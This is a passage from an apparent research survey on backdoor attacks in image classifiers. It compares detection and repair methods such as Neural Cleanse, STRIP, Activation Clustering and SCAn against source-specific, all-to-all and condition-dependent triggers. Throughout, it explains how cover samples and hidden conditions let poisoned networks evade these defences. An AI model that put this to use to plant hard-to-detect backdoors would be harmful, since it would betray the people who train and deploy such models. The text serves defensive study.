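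Comparing labels has a further problem at X = 10, because every class is a target and there is no clean class to compare them with. Even if the backdoor made all ten patterns smaller, none would be an outlier.

A defender who searches with pictures from the source class can still find the pattern. Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LOTUS*, planted several known attacks in CIFAR-10 networks as source-specific backdoors from class 0 to class 9. They gave each detection method 100 clean pictures of class 0 and used it to search for a pattern that would make the network assign them another label. Neural Cleanse and two related methods then detected the plain patch attack. A small pattern was enough again because the search used only pictures on which the trigger works.

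A defender who doesn't know the source class has to try every pair of classes, which on GTSRB means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Neural Cleanse suggests searching over groups of classes, which would take about 230 searches. Tang and colleagues argue that this shortcut fails, because a method that finds 6.5% of the targets when given pictures from mixed classes cannot identify which group to examine further.

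The same pairwise search should in principle expose an all-to-all backdoor. For clean cat images, the pattern that changes the predicted label to "deer" should be much smaller than the patterns for the other eight labels, so each source class would have its own outlier.

### Predictions that survive blending, pasting and scaling

STRIP tests one picture at a time by blending it with a series of randomly chosen clean ones and recording how much the network's predictions vary. Blending usually changes the predictions, so if they barely change, the picture probably carries a trigger that decides the label by itself.

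The idealised scores show how the picture's class affects this test. Suppose an even blend of a cat and a frog scores 5 for each class, and the trigger keeps its full strength.

| Backdoor | Highest scores on a triggered cat blended with a frog |
|---|---|
| All-to-one | airplane 12, cat 5, frog 5 |
| Source-specific, as a fixed shift | airplane 5, frog 5 |
| All-to-all, with the ten ReLU units described earlier | deer 6, horse 6, cat 5, frog 5 |

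The all-to-one network predicts one class with high confidence whatever image the defender blends in. The source-specific and all-to-all networks' predictions are about as uncertain as a clean network's would be. In the all-to-all network, the trigger still works at full strength, but when the input is an even blend of a cat and a frog, the prediction splits evenly between their two target classes.

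Tang and colleagues attribute part of STRIP's failure to the number of classes. Its false-positive rate is 21.6% on CIFAR-10, where a blended picture has a one in ten chance of coming from the source class, and 75.4% on GTSRB, where the chance is one in 43. To test this explanation, they blended every input only with pictures of the source class, an advantage a real defender would not have. False positives fell to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 but only to 54.2% on GTSRB, far above the 1.8% for all-to-one backdoors. They explain that laying one picture over another destroys some of the source-class features even when both pictures belong to the same class.

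SentiNet cuts out the region that matters most for a prediction, pastes it onto other clean pictures and counts how many change label. Tang and colleagues gave it the exact trigger so that it could not fail by cutting out the wrong region, but it still wrongly flagged 82.6% of clean pictures at 95% detection. The count of changed labels is close to a false-trigger rate, which the attacker in a source-specific backdoor has made low with cover samples. Without cover samples, the same kind of box trigger sent even random pictures of no class to the target almost every time, so pasting would have exposed it.

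Two newer methods amplify the network's signals instead of mixing pictures. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values, and IBD-PSC multiplies the parameters of the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the activations between other layers. This amplification quickly changes predictions on clean pictures, but not predictions that rest on an all-to-one trigger. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, in which the network has learned the trigger far more strongly than the label requires.

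They repeated the IBD-PSC test for several values of X and counted how many triggered pictures kept the attacker's label as they amplified more layers. The label was stable only at X = 1. For larger X it disappeared about as quickly as the correct label did on clean pictures. The two-step account predicts this, because if the network has to recognise the cat before it can answer "deer", anything that stops it recognising cats also stops the backdoor.

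### Neurons that only the backdoor uses

Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, on the assumption that the backdoor relies on them. An all-to-one backdoor can rely on such neurons alone. A class-dependent backdoor relies at least partly on the neurons that recognise cats and frogs, and pruning those would ruin the classifier. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason Fine-Pruning works poorly when X is above 1.

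A detector for the square that all the classes share could still be a weak point. The measurements are consistent with Fine-Pruning being partly effective. With 100 poisoned samples, it roughly halved the success of the cyclic all-to-all rule. At a poisoning rate of 0.6%, the rule still succeeded 44.6% of the time after pruning. The spread between runs was 11 to 25 points, so the method removed much of the backdoor in some networks and little in others.

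ABS, another detection method, looks for single neurons whose activation sharply changes the prediction. On CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged 64.3% of clean networks when detecting 95% of those with source-specific backdoors. Tang and colleagues suggest that several neurons respond to the trigger in these networks and that source-class features also contribute to their activation, so the trigger alone doesn't change any one neuron much.

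Two other methods repair a network without singling out neurons. One uses a generative model to clean up the network, and the other compares it with a copy trained further on noisy data. In tests, the first lowered the success rate of source-specific attacks from 76% to 74%, and the second from 98% to 92%.

### Two groups of pictures under one label

After training, the pictures labelled "airplane" include real airplanes and cats with the trigger. The network gives both the same label for different reasons, so its internal representations of them may differ.

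Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this into a method that needs no trusted data:

1. Train the network on the suspect data and record the last hidden layer's activations for every training picture.
2. Sort the pictures by label and compress each group's activations to ten numbers per picture, using independent component analysis.
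3. Split each group into two clusters with K-means.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

Tang and colleagues found that this works on all-to-one backdoors but fails on most source-specific ones, where the triggered pictures are not clearly separate from the clean ones. They say that spectral signatures, another method that looks for poisoned pictures in the main directions of variation, fails for the same reason, but give no figures for it.

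The 2018 paper had already tested class-dependent backdoors, though, and found them easy to detect. For handwritten digits it used the cyclic all-to-all rule, in which a triggered 5 gets the label 6. With 10% of the data poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean pictures with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation came from what the network had learned. The paper also reached 100% accuracy on road signs, with stop signs relabelled as speed-limit signs. That experiment is weaker evidence about class dependence, because it had one source class and the paper describes no cover samples.

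Chen and colleagues explain their result by the same dependence on class that is supposed to hide the backdoor. In their account, the network labels a triggered 5 as a 6 because it detects both the features of a 5 and the trigger. The features of a 5 remain in the representation, and a network that still tells clean 5s from clean 6s has to represent the two digits differently. In a plot of one of their experiments, the poisoned pictures lay close to the clean pictures of their source classes.

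Their best way of judging a cluster uses this directly. They removed the suspect cluster, trained a new network without it and used that network to classify the removed pictures. For six classes of digits with poisoned labels, it assigned between 90% and 98% of the removed pictures to their true source class. For a clean cluster, it mostly predicted the label the pictures already had. The defender can therefore learn which class the attacker started from, as well as which pictures to discard.

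The two papers agree that class features survive in the representations of triggered pictures, but disagree about whether clustering can find those pictures. Digits are an easy case because the classes are far apart and pictures within a class vary little. Even there, the simpler test, which rates the two clusters by their silhouette coefficient, gave similar scores to some clean and poisoned classes. Clean classes scored at most 0.11, and two of the ten poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09. Tang and colleagues used this score to judge the traffic signs, so part of the difference may come from the choice of test.

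SCAn, Tang and colleagues' method, shows that the two groups are still there. It treats each representation as the sum of an identity, which is the same for all pictures of a class, and a variation, such as lighting or pose, which follows the same distribution in every class. A small clean set, 0.3% of the dataset in one test, is enough to estimate the variation. SCAn then splits each class into the two groups that fit best and calculates how much better two identities explain the class than one. It flags classes where that improvement is unusually large compared with the others.

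A small calculation shows why knowledge from other classes helps. Suppose pictures of one class have a spread of 10 along a "lighting" direction and 1 along another direction, and the poisoned pictures, a sixth of the class, lie 4 units away from the clean ones along the second direction. Splitting the class at its average lighting reduces the average squared distance to the nearest centre by 64. Splitting it into clean and poisoned pictures reduces that distance by

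1/6 × 5/6 × 4² = 2.2

so K-means would separate bright pictures from dark ones. If the defender first divides each direction by its normal spread, the lighting split gains 0.64 and the poison split still gains 2.2. The best split of a clean class would gain about 0.64, so the target class stands out.

The defender can learn the normal spread only from clean pictures. Independent component analysis usually rescales the directions too, but it uses the spread within the suspect class, which includes the gap between the two groups. In the example, this reduces the gain from the poison split to about 0.69, barely above the gain from the lighting split. Activation Clustering would then be unreliable on such a class, though the backdoor would still be detectable.

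In an online setting, SCAn needs about 50 triggered pictures before it can reliably recognise more. When the attacker used a different trigger for each target class, SCAn began to miss some targets at eight triggers with a clean set of 1% of the data. More clean data fixed this as long as fewer than half the classes were targets. An all-to-all backdoor makes every class a target, so comparing classes with one another would no longer single any out. Each class should still contain two groups, as the digits did, but a defender would have to compare each class with a fixed standard.

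### What six defences left of all-to-X backdoors

Wang and colleagues tested whether all-to-X backdoors survive defences. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with the white square, applied six defences and measured how often the attack still worked. The defences were Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning, IBD-PSC, SCALE-UP, Anti-Backdoor Learning and a method called the Victim and the Beneficiary. The last two separate out the pictures that a network fits fastest early in training, which are the poisoned ones under an all-to-one rule.

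At a poisoning rate of 5%, every defence cut the all-to-one backdoor's success rate from 97.4% to about 12% or less. The table shows how two of them performed as the number of targets rose.

| X | No defence | After the Victim and the Beneficiary | After IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 0.7% | about 12% or less |
| 2 | 89.2% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 58.9% | 43.0% |
| 8 | – | 85.7% | 51.6% |
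| 10 | 86.7% | 85.4% | 72.5% |

The defences gradually weaken as the trigger supplies less of the information about the label. At X = 2 both still work well. At X = 10 the Victim and the Beneficiary has almost no effect, which is consistent with the loss curves, where poisoned pictures are no easier to fit than clean ones. The IBD-PSC results at X = 5 and X = 8 have a spread of about 35 points between runs, so the averages combine networks where the defence succeeded with others where it failed.

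IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP normally only detect triggered inputs. To compare them with the other methods, Wang and colleagues used each to select 1% of the training pictures, then trained the network to unlearn those pictures. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 pictures, while a 5% poisoning rate means 2,500 are poisoned. The attack success rates therefore reflect both detection and unlearning, and a high rate does not prove that detection failed completely.

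A backdoor can have many targets without defeating IBD-PSC. When Wang and colleagues tested IBD-PSC on an attack that gives each target a patch of a different brightness, it held the success rate below 40% however many targets there were, against 72.5% for the single-trigger all-to-all backdoor. Each patch leaves the same overlearned signal as an all-to-one trigger. With two targets, however, the single-trigger backdoor was also easy to remove, so the difference appears only once the input's class has to supply much of the information about the target.

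The all-to-X backdoors lost much of their advantage at low poisoning rates. The next table shows how often the cyclic all-to-all rule succeeds at these rates after each defence. With no defence, it succeeds 43.8% of the time at a 0.2% poisoning rate and 75.9% of the time at 0.5%.

| Defence | 0.2% poisoned | 0.4% poisoned | 0.6% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 40.9% | 43.4% | 68.1% |
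| IBD-PSC | 35.0% | 53.7% | 63.9% |
| SCALE-UP | 37.9% | 51.5% | 57.4% |
| Fine-Pruning | 23.1% | 29.6% | 44.6% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 2.3% | 10.3% | 44.1% |

At 0.2% poisoning, Anti-Backdoor Learning kept success rates below 4% for every X from 2 to 10, with random, cyclic and optimised mappings. This is the clearest exception to the claim that class-dependent backdoors survive current defences. It is puzzling because the method depends on poisoned pictures being easy to fit, and at X = 10 they are not. The method's altered training and unlearning step may wipe out a backdoor that the network has only half learned, even if the method did not find the poisoned pictures. Counting the poisoned pictures among those it isolated would settle this. At 0.6%, the defence lost most of its effect, so an attacker can get past it by adding more poisoned pictures.

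Better mappings did not make the backdoor easier to remove. The optimised mappings that raised attack success without a defence also raised it after a defence in 58 of 72 comparisons, by 13.5 points on average at X = 10. Seven of the 14 exceptions were at the 0.2% rate.

### Conditions other than class

All these results could come from the trigger's dependence on class in particular, or from any condition that stops the trigger from working on most images. Testing attacks that use other conditions can distinguish the two explanations.

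Cheng and colleagues made the attack depend on groups within a class. They divide the pictures of one source class into four groups by visual features and give each group its own trigger, which should work on that group only. The attacker controls the training and can add correctly labelled pictures that carry the wrong trigger for their group. The table covers one CIFAR-10 network design as this restriction gets stricter. For the reason given earlier with the square and the circle, training on pictures with one wrong trigger does not make the network ignore a right trigger that appears next to a wrong one.

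| Correctly labelled pictures added | Success with the right trigger | Success with one wrong trigger | Success with combined triggers | Neural Cleanse anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 5.3 |
| With one wrong trigger | 94.2% | 19.0% | 73.9% | 2.2 |
| With one wrong trigger, and with the right and a wrong one together | 91.4% | 14.2% | 0.02% | 1.2 |

The index falls from far above the cut-off of 2 to well below it, although the source class, target and network design stay the same. In the detection tests, the defender again had pictures of the correct source class. These exposed a plain patch with one source class but not this attack, because the 100 pictures came from different groups and no small pattern worked on all of them. The strict version lowers the attack's success rate by about seven points. It also resisted Fine-Pruning better than the seven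 older attacks in the comparison. On a different network, its success rate after pruning was 44.9%, while the plain patch fell to 0.5% and none of the others kept more than about 22%.

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, used a condition that pictures from any class can meet. Their trigger, a white square, works on any kind of traffic sign, but only if it is raining in the picture. For faces, the condition is a smile, an open mouth or glasses. The attacker relabels triggered pictures that meet the condition and adds triggered pictures that don't meet it as cover samples.

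Like a source-specific backdoor, this attack needs enough cover samples to keep the trigger from working on the wrong pictures. With rain as the condition and 12% of the data modified, the attack succeeded on 98.9% of triggered rainy signs and 1.1% of triggered dry ones. With 1% modified, the rates were 72.4% and 21.5%.

Neural Cleanse classified all of these networks as clean, with average anomaly indices between 1.5 and 1.8. On traffic signs, STRIP missed 99.5% of the triggered rainy signs at a false alarm rate of 5% on clean pictures. Fine-Pruning began to weaken the backdoor only after it had removed almost 90% of the neurons in the fully connected layer, when the classifier had already lost much of its accuracy. These backdoors had no condition on the input's class, so such a condition is not necessary for weakening the traces.

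SCAn found nearly every source-specific backdoor but missed 62.2% of the poisoned traffic-sign datasets, 71.8% of the face datasets and 90.3% of the digit datasets. Ma and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that SCAn assumes the poisoned pictures in a class form a second identity. This explains little on its own, because SCAn still detects ordinary all-to-one attacks, where the poisoned pictures can also come from many classes. The second is that SCAn treats rain, or an open mouth, as part of the harmless variation that all classes share, but the attacker has used these features as the trigger.

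A condition on the trigger alone does not hide a backdoor in the same way. In a composite attack, the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects that works only when all of them are present. Ma and colleagues report that existing defences can still detect these attacks. The complete combination works on any picture, so the defender can test it on whatever pictures are available.

A backdoor that works only on pictures meeting some condition escapes detection when most of the defender's test pictures don't meet it. Class is the easiest condition to check because the dataset already lists the classes, and trying every ordered pair on CIFAR-10 takes 90 searches. The defender has no such list of weather conditions, facial expressions or learned groups of cats. Cheng and colleagues tested a defender who knew the attack used groups and divided the source class before searching. The attack still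 escaped detection because the defender could not easily guess the attacker's groups.
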